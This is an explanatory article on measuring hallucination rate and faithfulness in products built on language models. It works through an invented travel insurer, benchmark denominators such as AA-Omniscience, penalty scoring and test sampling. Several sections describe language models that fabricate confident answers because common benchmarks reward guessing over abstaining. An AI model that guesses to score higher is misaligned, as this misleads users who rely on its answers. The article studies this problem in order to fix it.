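# Hallucination rate and faithfulness as measures of reliability in products built on language models

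## What hallucination rate and faithfulness measure

Hallucination rate and faithfulness measure how far people can trust the answers of a product built on a large language model, such as a customer-service chatbot or a document summariser. The hallucination rate is the share of the product's outputs that are incorrect. Faithfulness is how far the text supplied to the model supports the statements in its answer, whether or not that text is true. Companies that sell or run these products report such figures as evidence of reliability, and their customers have reason to ask for them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the AI company Anthropic of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability (hallucinations, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them).

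### Where false answers come from

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. It writes a reply by repeating that prediction. The likely continuation is often true, but when it is false, the sentence usually reads just as smoothly.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

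Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate its training text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. The researchers consider using the model's probabilities to sort an even mix of valid and false statements, and prove that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that task. They also derive a bound for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage.

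Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. But most of the tests they use to judge progress give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a response in which the product declines to answer or says it does not know. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but abstains when uncertain.

*PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models about concepts that do not exist, summarizes earlier findings that models fabricate more often the rarer a concept is in their training text. A company's internal rules are extremely rare in that text, which may include only an old version of them or none at all.

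### Answering from documents

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from passages retrieved from a document collection. The company splits its documents into short passages and stores them in a searchable form. When a user asks a question, a search component finds the passages that match it best, and the product gives them to the model with the question. Any source text the model is given when it answers, including these passages, is called the context.

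An invented travel insurer, used as an example throughout, runs a help assistant on its website that answers questions from the insurer's policy documents. A customer asks what to do about a stolen suitcase. The assistant finds one passage in the documents: "Report stolen luggage to the local police within 48 hours and send us the police report." It answers: "Report the theft to the police within 48 hours. Send us the police report. You can upload it on our website. We pay within five working days."

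Suppose the passage comes from last year's policy booklet, which nobody removed from the collection. The insurer has since cut the deadline for reporting to the police to 24 hours. It does accept uploads on its website, though the passage does not mention them. Payment takes up to 20 working days.

The assistant's answer contains four claims, which are statements that can be checked separately. Each claim can be checked for whether the context supports it and whether it is true. Factual correctness is agreement with the facts, regardless of what text the model was given. The four claims cover every combination of supported or unsupported and true or false.

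| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the passage** | "Send us the police report." | "Report the theft to the police within 48 hours." (The limit is now 24.) |
| **Not supported by the passage** | "You can upload it on our website." | "We pay within five working days." (Payment takes up to 20.) |

The passage supports two of the four claims, so faithfulness measured per claim is 50%. The share of true claims is also 50%, but the two true claims are not the same two that the passage supports. If the insurer now instructs the model to leave out everything the passage does not contain, faithfulness rises to 100%, but the wrong police deadline stays in the answer. The answer is incorrect before and after the change, and both times it counts as one hallucination in a rate calculated as a share of answers given. The rate can also be calculated as a share of questions, claims, or questions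 not answered correctly, and the result depends on which is used.

A grader assigns the labels "true" and "supported". The grader may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. It can judge the invented assistant's faithfulness from the passage and the answer alone. Judging factual correctness requires the insurer's current rules, which somebody has to keep up to date.

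Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, that a RAG product has two parts that can fail separately. The search may retrieve the wrong passages, in which case the model writes a coherent answer from bad evidence. Or the search may work and the model may misread the passages or add to them. The company cannot tell from the final answer alone which part to repair. Faithfulness is worth measuring because it isolates the second part, even though it does not measure whether the answer is true. In their example, a pharmaceutical assistant retrieves dosage guidelines and then adds a warning about when not to take the drug, which no retrieved document contains. Badagi and colleagues call the warning fabricated, but it would lower the faithfulness score even if a pharmacist would confirm it.

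### Two cases that reached a tribunal or a court

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that none of the sources the summaries cited made these connections, which puts them in the bottom right cell of the table, as unsupported and false. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. Lucas (2026) concludes in *What the Munich Google ruling means for insurers* that disclaimers do not protect the operator.

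An older Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is harder to classify. It was a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

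The chatbot misstated the airline's policy. Its statement may also have been unsupported by the text it worked from, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. If the linked page was in the context, the chatbot contradicted its source, and a faithfulness check should have caught the error. If the chatbot drew on older or badly worded text, the statement may have been supported but false, like the 48 hours in the invented insurer's booklet, in which case a faithfulness check would have passed it.

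### One word for both failures

People call both failures "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word came to cover both. Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the word came to mean factual error in general.

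Liu and colleagues give an example in which the two senses conflict. A model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

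*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucination into "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose reserving the term for output that is inconsistent with the model's training text or with the context, and treating factual error as a separate problem. By their definition, a model that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics because its training text ends in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating. If a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and a model answers "Paris" when asked where they took place according to the document, it is hallucinating, even though the Games were in Paris. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality in this way.

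Bang and colleagues argue for the narrow sense on the practical ground that the two problems need different fixes. Training a model to abstain when uncertain prevents fabrication but gives it no new information, whereas supplying documents can correct its facts. The narrow sense is hard to apply, though, because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training text. Bang and colleagues themselves build test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. A company that buys access to a model has the same problem, and its customers care little whether a wrong answer agrees with the training text.

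Liu and colleagues would require every evaluator to name the reference against which claims count as true or false, and the rule for deciding between sources that conflict. For the invented insurer, using the retrieved passage as the reference gives something close to faithfulness, and using the current rules gives factual correctness. Their measure differs from faithfulness in how it treats claims the reference doesn't address. In one of their examples, the retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no capital, from a 1933 film, and the model names a capital and adds a population of two million. The capital is false because it contradicts the document. They label the population "unknown" because the document doesn't mention it, and under their definition an unknown claim does not make an answer a hallucination. A faithfulness grader would mark the same claim as unsupported.

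Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents with confidence. It also notes an objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" is still ambiguous, because NIST's definition also covers output that diverges from the input or contradicts earlier statements.

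This loose usage also affects the reported figures. Badagi and colleagues define hallucination rate as the percentage of outputs that contain ungrounded or fabricated content, so it measures support more than truth. If the invented assistant had given only the two supported claims from the table, its answer would contain no hallucination by this definition, but a customer who went to the police on the second day would be too late. If it had given only the two true claims, the answer would still count as a hallucination, because the passage does not mention uploads. A buyer who compares hallucination rates from two vendors therefore needs to know which definition each vendor used. Keeping "hallucination rate" for incorrect outputs and "faithfulness" for support at least gives the two quantities separate names.

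### What a buyer means by reliable

The manager who buys the invented assistant for the insurer wants it to be right often enough for the job, give the same answer to the same question on different days, warn the customer when it is unsure, and avoid mistakes that do serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, describe reliability in terms of qualities similar to the last three and measure those qualities separately from accuracy.

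A hallucination rate measures how often answers are wrong. Faithfulness measures correctness only indirectly, and only as far as the source documents are correct and current. Both reveal little about consistency. If an insurer's assistant answers 5% of questions incorrectly, the rate is the same whether it fails on the same few questions every day, which the insurer can find and fix, or on different ones each time, which leaves customers unable to tell which answers to trust. Some hallucination rates account for abstentions, but an assistant can abstain on easy questions and answer hard ones confidently, so a low rate does not show that it abstains when it should.

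The measures also leave out how serious an error is, unless the evaluator records severity separately. The hypothetical assistant's wrong payment time and wrong police deadline each count as one false claim. A customer who believes the wrong payment time waits a few weeks longer than expected for the money, but one who believes the wrong police deadline, which counts as faithful, may lose the payout altogether.

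## Choosing what to count and what to divide by

A hallucination rate divides a number of wrong outputs by a larger number. Companies differ in what they count and what they divide by, and these choices can affect the rate more than the product's quality does. Two companies could grade the same thousand answers identically, and one could report a rate of 10% and the other 50%.

### Three rates from the same answers

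Suppose the invented travel insurer is choosing between two versions of its help assistant. It asks each version the same 1,000 questions, and a grader labels every response right, wrong or declined. Version A gets 800 right and 100 wrong, and declines 100. Version B, which runs on a smaller and cheaper model, gets 500 right and 120 wrong, and declines 380.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | Version A | Version B |
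|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | wrong ÷ all questions | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12% |
| answers given | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 100 ÷ 900 = 11.1% | 120 ÷ 620 = 19.4% |
| questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (all questions − right) | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% | 120 ÷ 500 = 24% |

Dividing wrong answers by all questions gives the chance that a customer who asks something gets a wrong answer. Dividing them by answers given gives the chance that an answer the customer receives is wrong. Version A does better on both. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly reverses the ranking, because this rate covers only the cases where the assistant fails to give the right answer. In those cases, version A gives a wrong answer half the time and version B about a quarter of the time.

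An insurer that bought version B because of its 24% rate would be making a mistake. Version B gives customers 300 fewer right answers and 20 more wrong ones. Its rate is low because it often declines to answer, and each declined question adds to the denominator.

The same rate can also rise when the product improves. Suppose the insurer adds a missing document to the collection, and version A now correctly answers 50 of the questions it used to decline. It gives 850 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and declines 50 questions. No customer is worse off, but the 100 wrong answers make up two-thirds of the 150 questions not answered correctly, so the rate has risen from 50% to 67%.

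An advantage of this denominator is that nobody can lower the rate by adding easy questions to the test. If the insurer added 1,000 questions that both versions always get right, such as what its phone number is, version A's wrong answers would fall from 10% to 5% of all questions, though the assistant had not changed. They would stay at 50% of the questions not answered correctly.

### AA-Omniscience

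Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, publishes a hallucination rate with this denominator. The rate comes from a benchmark of 6,000 questions, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), that covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A question-writing program drew the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed the ambiguous ones and those that depended on one particular source. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it removed a question about the date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The researchers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough.

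The models answer from memory, without documents or search tools, so the benchmark does not test a RAG product. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then gives each response one of four labels. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested detail, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

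Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

A partially correct answer therefore lowers the rate just as an abstention does. They also report accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score from −100 to 100, which is the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly.

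The first results show how much the denominator matters. The table gives three models' accuracy and hallucination rate, as reported by Jackson and colleagues, and two columns calculated from those figures. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate, as published | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong ÷ (right + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
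| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at the launch, less than a third of GPT-5's, because it answered fewer questions. When the two models did answer, they were wrong about equally often. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Haiku may suit products that can pass a question on to a search tool, because it tends to identify when it needs one. Without such a tool, users would get few right answers. Two days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first for both accuracy and net score, despite a hallucination rate of 88%.

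All these rates come from questions chosen to be difficult, so an 88% rate here does not mean that a model gives wrong answers to 88% of everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues also warn against assuming that their groupings of models hold for questions of a different difficulty.

### Version 1.1 and its leaders

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version and those that had become too easy to separate the models. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones, and it warns that the scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Most models' net scores fell, though the models had not changed. Removing questions that every model answers correctly lowers accuracy and net score but does not change the hallucination rate, for the same reason that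 adding easy questions does not change it. The other revisions could change all three measures.

The grader has changed as well. Jackson and colleagues picked Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, which agreed with human graders better than the three other models they tested. In August 2026, two months before version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna. It reported that the whole update, which also changed the graders of two other benchmarks, changed most models' scores on its overall index by less than a point. A vendor who quotes an AA-Omniscience rate should therefore also give the version and date.

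On the current results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures is the share of all questions it answers incorrectly, about 12%. Dividing that by the 21% of questions it does not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The page's summary does not include their accuracy, but neither model is in the top three by net score, so their net scores can be no higher than the third-place score of 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would reach that score by getting about 65% of questions right, so the accuracy of these two cannot be much above 65%. Fable 5.2 gives at least 13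 more right answers per hundred questions than either of them, and roughly 8 to 11 more wrong ones.

The headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate". That is fair on this benchmark, as long as readers understand that the 4% is calculated only over the questions Carbon failed to answer correctly. Hallucination rate should be read alongside accuracy, as the third-place model shows. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8% and, as its name indicates, only 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Artificial Analysis noted in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that larger models tend to know more, so a model this small probably has a low rate because it declines to answer most questions.

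The choice of denominator also affects the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, a score out of 100 that combines nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in the index and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 knew the answer to one more question in every hundred and answered it correctly instead of abstaining. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its 12 wrong answers would be divided by the 20 questions it failed to answer correctly, instead of 21, which would raise its hallucination rate from 57% to 60% and subtract 0.14 points. Its index score would therefore fall slightly, even though the model knew more and made no additional mistakes. The net score does not have this flaw, because an additional right answer always raises it.

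### Penalties and guessing

The net score is one of a family of scoring rules that give one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and minus *k* points for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues set *k* at 1. Some tests of commercial RAG products also subtract points for errors. In an ordinary accuracy score, *k* is zero, and Kalai and colleagues, in a 2026 *Nature* paper, blame this scoring for rewarding guesses. If the insurer's version A guessed at the 100 questions it now declines and got 10 of them right, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 81%, and its wrong answers would rise from 100 to 190.

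How large a penalty discourages guessing depends on how sure the model is. Let *p* be the probability that its answer is right. Answering then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Answering pays when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) is at least zero, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. An insurer that wants its assistant to answer only when its confidence is at least 90% should therefore subtract nine points for every wrong answer in its tests.

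The rule helps only a model whose confidence is a good estimate of its accuracy, because the score penalizes overconfidence as well as ignorance. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of a group of answers but gets 70% of them right. With a penalty of 3, it will answer because 90% is above the 75% threshold, and it will lose an average of 0.2 points per answer.

The instructions also need to state the penalty for a wrong answer. "Only if confident" could mean 50% or 95% confident, and a model that applies the 95% threshold will lose points on AA-Omniscience by declining questions it had a good chance of answering correctly. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which the test instructions state how many points a wrong answer loses. A tester can then raise the penalty and see whether the model abstains more. Kalai and colleagues also want the established benchmarks that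 dominate the rankings to change their scoring, and doubt that more hallucination tests will help much while those benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can decide which model scores higher. In September 2026, still using the old question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers had risen from 22.0% to 23.8%. Right and wrong answers had both increased by 1.8 percentage points, so with a penalty of 1 the two models' net scores were equal. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 would have scored about −1 and Fable 5.1 about −4.

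One objection to these scores is that abstaining inconveniences customers, who then have to phone the insurer or search the policy booklet, and may give up. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The tested model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

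One can meet the objection by penalizing abstentions too. If an abstention loses *d* points, answering is worthwhile when *p* is at least (*k* − *d*) ÷ (*k* + 1). With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer and half a point for an abstention, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%.

Suppose the insurer now tries a version C, which gets 600 of the 1,000 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 380. Compared with version A, it gives 200 fewer right answers and 80 fewer wrong ones. If abstentions carry no penalty, version C scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above 2.5 points. If each abstention loses half a point, the penalty must be above 4.25. The insurer has to set these penalties according to what its customers stand to lose, and it may want a heavier one for a wrong police deadline than for a wrong payment time. It can reject version B without setting them, because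 version B has fewer right answers, more wrong ones and more abstentions than version A, and so scores lower whatever the penalties are.

### Claims or whole answers

So far each answer has been simply right or wrong. But the assistant's answer about the stolen suitcase contained four claims, two of them false, and a grader can count claims instead:

wrong claims ÷ all claims.

The rate per claim nearly always looks better than the rate per answer. Suppose 2% of the claims in a product's answers are wrong, each answer contains 20 claims, and errors occur independently. The chance that all 20 claims are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about 33% of the answers contain at least one error. For answers of four claims, like the one about the suitcase, the figure is about 8%. To keep errors out of 95% of its 20-claim answers, the company would need to cut the rate per claim to about 0.26%.

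Errors are often not independent. If the search retrieves last year's policy booklet, several claims in the same answer may be wrong. If 100 answers contain 20 claims each and 40 of the 2,000 claims are wrong, the errors could all be in two answers or be spread across 40. A 2% error rate per claim can therefore mean that anywhere from 2% to 40% of answers contain an error, so a company that wants the rate per answer has to count it directly.

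The rate per claim is also easy to improve by making answers longer. If the assistant added four true but unhelpful claims to its answer about the suitcase, such as the opening hours of the claims office, the share of wrong claims would drop from 50% to 25%, but the customer would still have the wrong police deadline. The method of averaging matters too. If one answer makes a single claim, which is wrong, and another makes 19 claims, all correct, then 5% of all the claims are wrong, but the average of the two answers' rates is 50%. Faithfulness scores raise the same issue, because a grader can report either the share of claims that are supported or the share of answers in which every claim is supported.

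Developers may prefer to count individual claims, because this shows how much there is to fix and captures an improvement from five errors in an answer to one. Someone who has to rely on a whole document needs the rate per answer. Artificial Analysis judges each piece of work as a whole in Harvey LAB-AA, its version of a legal benchmark, which gives AI systems 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A piece of work gets no credit if it contains a single material hallucination when checked against the source documents, even if it meets every other requirement. Graders have to decide which errors are serious enough to count as material.

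## Choosing the test questions and how many to ask

A rate describes only the questions in the test. The invented travel insurer wants to know how often its assistant will give customers wrong answers, so it needs questions like the ones customers will ask, and enough of them that the result does not depend much on luck.

### Where the questions come from

A random sample of logged questions reflects customers' wording and mix of topics. But there are no logs before launch, and a random sample contains few questions on rare topics. If 2% of the insurer's customers ask about medical emergencies abroad, a sample of 400 will include about eight such questions. Somebody also has to work out the right answer to each question, and may be tempted to drop the awkward ones. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) took questions that users had asked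 an assistant at the software company Pegasystems, and had an expert keep only the relevant and sensible ones. The 94 that remained were easier to grade, but users will still ask the kinds of questions the expert removed.

Experts can write questions on rare and dangerous topics, and they know the answers, but their time is expensive, so their test sets tend to be small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. Experts also tend to use the policy's vocabulary where a customer would type "bag late, what do I get". And they may misjudge which questions will be hard for a model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, estimated the difficulty of test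 questions from the results of 22 leading models. On one set of science questions, those estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of this work.

A language model can generate hundreds of questions, with answers, from the company's documents. Kucia and Gawlik compared such questions with real ones for a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026). Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. One generated question was a full sentence about the administrative requirements for next semester's registration, whereas the students wrote questions such as "Timetable?" and "Session end date?" The generated questions averaged 15.7 words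 and the students' questions averaged 6.8.

The topics differed as well. The generated questions drew on 165 pages and documents, while the students' questions drew on only 53. The academic calendar answered a quarter of the student questions that had a source. No page answered 49% of the students' questions, because they needed live or personal information or were too vague. Every generated question had a source, since the generator worked from the documents.

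The chatbot's search component placed the right page among its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the configuration, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions that had a source. Even the lower figures overstate how well the search worked, because a program that returned the same five popular pages for every question would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions. Relying on the generated questions would also have meant choosing the wrong configuration, a search that added keyword matching. It did best on those questions, but on the students' questions it did no better than the others and took eight times as long as the fastest. The students were answering a survey before launch, so their questions may be terser than those they would ask a working chatbot.

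Generated questions are still good enough for some decisions. Van Elburg and colleagues ranked versions of a RAG product on generated questions and on human ones, using four document collections. The two rankings mostly agreed when the versions differed in how they retrieved passages. When the versions used different language models, the rankings often disagreed and sometimes reversed. The evidence is weak because there were only four or five versions to rank and about 100 questions per set, but it suggests the insurer can tune its search on generated questions and should choose its model on real ones. Scores were consistently higher on the generated questions, so a rate measured on them probably makes the product look better than it is.

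Public benchmarks let a buyer compare products, but they contain nothing about the insurer's policies, and the models may have been trained on the answers. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that retrieval brought no significant gain in accuracy on several benchmarks, which suggests that the models could often answer from memory. A high score on such a benchmark is little evidence that retrieval works. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation program that hides its test data from model developers to keep it out of training sets (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

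### Covering rare topics without distorting the rate

To include enough questions about emergencies, the insurer can use stratified sampling. This method divides the logged questions into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. Suppose the insurer tests 400 questions from three strata.

| Topic | Share of real questions | Questions tested | Wrong answers | Wrong, share of questions tested |
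|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and payments | 80% | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| What the policy covers | 18% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Medical emergencies abroad | 2% | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The assistant got 21 of the 400 questions wrong, or 5.25%. That figure is too high as an estimate for real customers, because emergencies make up a quarter of the test and only 2% of the traffic. To correct it, the insurer multiplies each topic's rate by the topic's share of real questions and adds the results:

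0.80 × 2% + 0.18 × 5% + 0.02 × 12% = 2.74%.

*ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, uses the same weighted sum. Evaluators can also apply the weights after the test if the sample is unbalanced. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) does this because its program for rewriting questions in different styles failed more often on some questions than on others, which could leave too many easy questions in the sample.

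How to divide the 400 questions depends on what the insurer most wants to know. The sampler in *CoEval* (2026) guarantees every stratum at least an equal share of the total, which here would be 133 questions per topic. *ReLE* instead uses a rule from survey statistics, Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise overall rate for the money. The number of questions in each stratum is proportional to

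*W* × *S* ÷ √*c*,

where *W* is the stratum's share of the whole, *S* is the standard deviation of its scores (estimated from a small pilot) and *c* is the cost of each question. With equal costs and the error rates in the table, the rule gives 284 questions to claims, 99 to cover and 17 to emergencies. Seventeen questions are too few to learn much about the topic where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

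The insurer should also publish the rate for emergencies separately. If the assistant's error rate on emergencies doubled to 24%, the overall rate would rise only from 2.74% to 2.98%.

### Questions the documents cannot answer

Some customers will ask about things the documents do not cover. To test how the product handles this, a company can include unanswerable questions, whose answers it knows are missing from the documents. The right response to these is to abstain.

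*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used such questions to compare three commercial RAG products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions from a public benchmark, SimpleQA-Verified, collected one web document for each and loaded the same documents into all three products. They then found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer, and kept those 18 questions as unanswerable ones. They put all 1,000 questions to each product three times, which gave 54 unanswerable trials per product.

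| Product | Accuracy when answering | Abstained, share of all questions | Answered, share of 54 unanswerable trials | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 6 of 12 |
| Google Gemini | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 33 of 53 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 6 of 9 |

Google's product answered nearly every question whose answer was not in its documents, while the other two products declined most of them. A buyer who compared only accuracy on answered questions would miss this difference, because the three products scored almost the same.

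The paper by do Rosario and colleagues counts every answer to an unanswerable question as a violation, even a correct one. The documents do not contain the answer, so the model must have supplied it from memory or guessed. Such an answer is unsupported even when it is correct, and the customer cannot tell it from one that the documents support.

A customer may have no complaint about a correct answer to an unanswerable question, but Google's product was wrong in 20 of its 53 answers to such questions, or 38%, compared with 3% of all its answers. Those 20 were among about 90 wrong answers in the whole test, although unanswerable trials made up less than 2% of it. The questions were also about public facts, which a model may well have learned in training. If a customer asks the invented insurer's assistant about a deadline missing from its documents, the model may have learned only other insurers'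 deadlines. This is why do Rosario and colleagues expect more fabrication on private documents, though they did not test any.

The three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product had the lowest violation rate. They disclose this and have released their logs, and their product came last of the three on their main score, which subtracts four points for a wrong answer. After the test, they found that OpenAI's and Google's products had been instructed to rely on the documents and told how to decline, while CustomGPT.ai's had not. This should have put CustomGPT.ai's product at a disadvantage, but it still declined most often.

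Three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded each answer by majority vote, comparing it with the reference answer without knowing which product had written it. All three agreed on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. Each grader belonged to the same family as the model used in one of the products, which could bias its verdicts. This would affect the accuracy figures more than the violation rates, because a separate classifier decided whether a product had answered or abstained.

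The small number of unanswerable questions is a more serious limit. The count by question is three out of 18 for CustomGPT.ai's product and four for OpenAI's, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the gap between Google's product and the other two is large enough to rely on. Google's product ran on Gemini 3 Flash Preview with minimal reasoning, so the result does not show how Google's larger models would behave.

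A product can lower both its violation rate and its hallucination rate by declining to answer more often. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times on questions whose answers were in the collection. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no sources.

### Building the documents around the answers

It is laborious to confirm that a large collection of real documents doesn't contain an answer. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this problem with a method called RIKER, which starts from the answers. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, without a language model. The same people appear across documents, so the agent who closed a lease is also in the matching sales report. Because the database contains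 every fact, the program can generate questions with known answers and grade responses against them.

Some questions test for fabrication. Some of these ask about people or companies whose names the program kept out of the documents, so any specific answer must be invented. Others ask for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

A larger follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that finding facts and refusing to invent them were separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but invented answers to 53% of the probes. With about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of documents in the prompt, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the probes and the median model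 to about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers to at least 10%, and GLM 4.6 rose from 7% to 70%. A company should therefore run its probes with as much text in the prompt as its product will use.

Because the program can generate a new collection at any time, a model cannot have memorized the answers. Roig built four collections from the same settings to check that results carry over from one to another. Accuracy varied across the four by 1.5 percentage points for the two best models and by 6.1 for the weakest.

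RIKER's artificial documents are cleaner than real ones. They have no scanning errors and do not contradict each other, so testing on them would not show what happens when a collection contains both last year's policy booklet and this year's. Both studies also put the whole collection in the prompt, so they did not test a search component. Roig describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for good performance on real documents.

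The earlier study had only about 11 probe questions in its smallest collection and asked each one eight times. Qwen3-Next-80B had a fabrication rate of 40.9% on these, but only 7% at the same context length in the follow-up, which had more questions. The follow-up reports each model at its best setting, which may explain part of the difference, but Roig had already suspected that the first figure came from having too few questions.

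### How much of the rate is luck

Suppose the insurer draws 400 questions at random from its logs and the assistant gets 12 wrong, for a measured hallucination rate of 3% per question. Another 400 questions would probably have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the insurer drew new questions and calculated a new range many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

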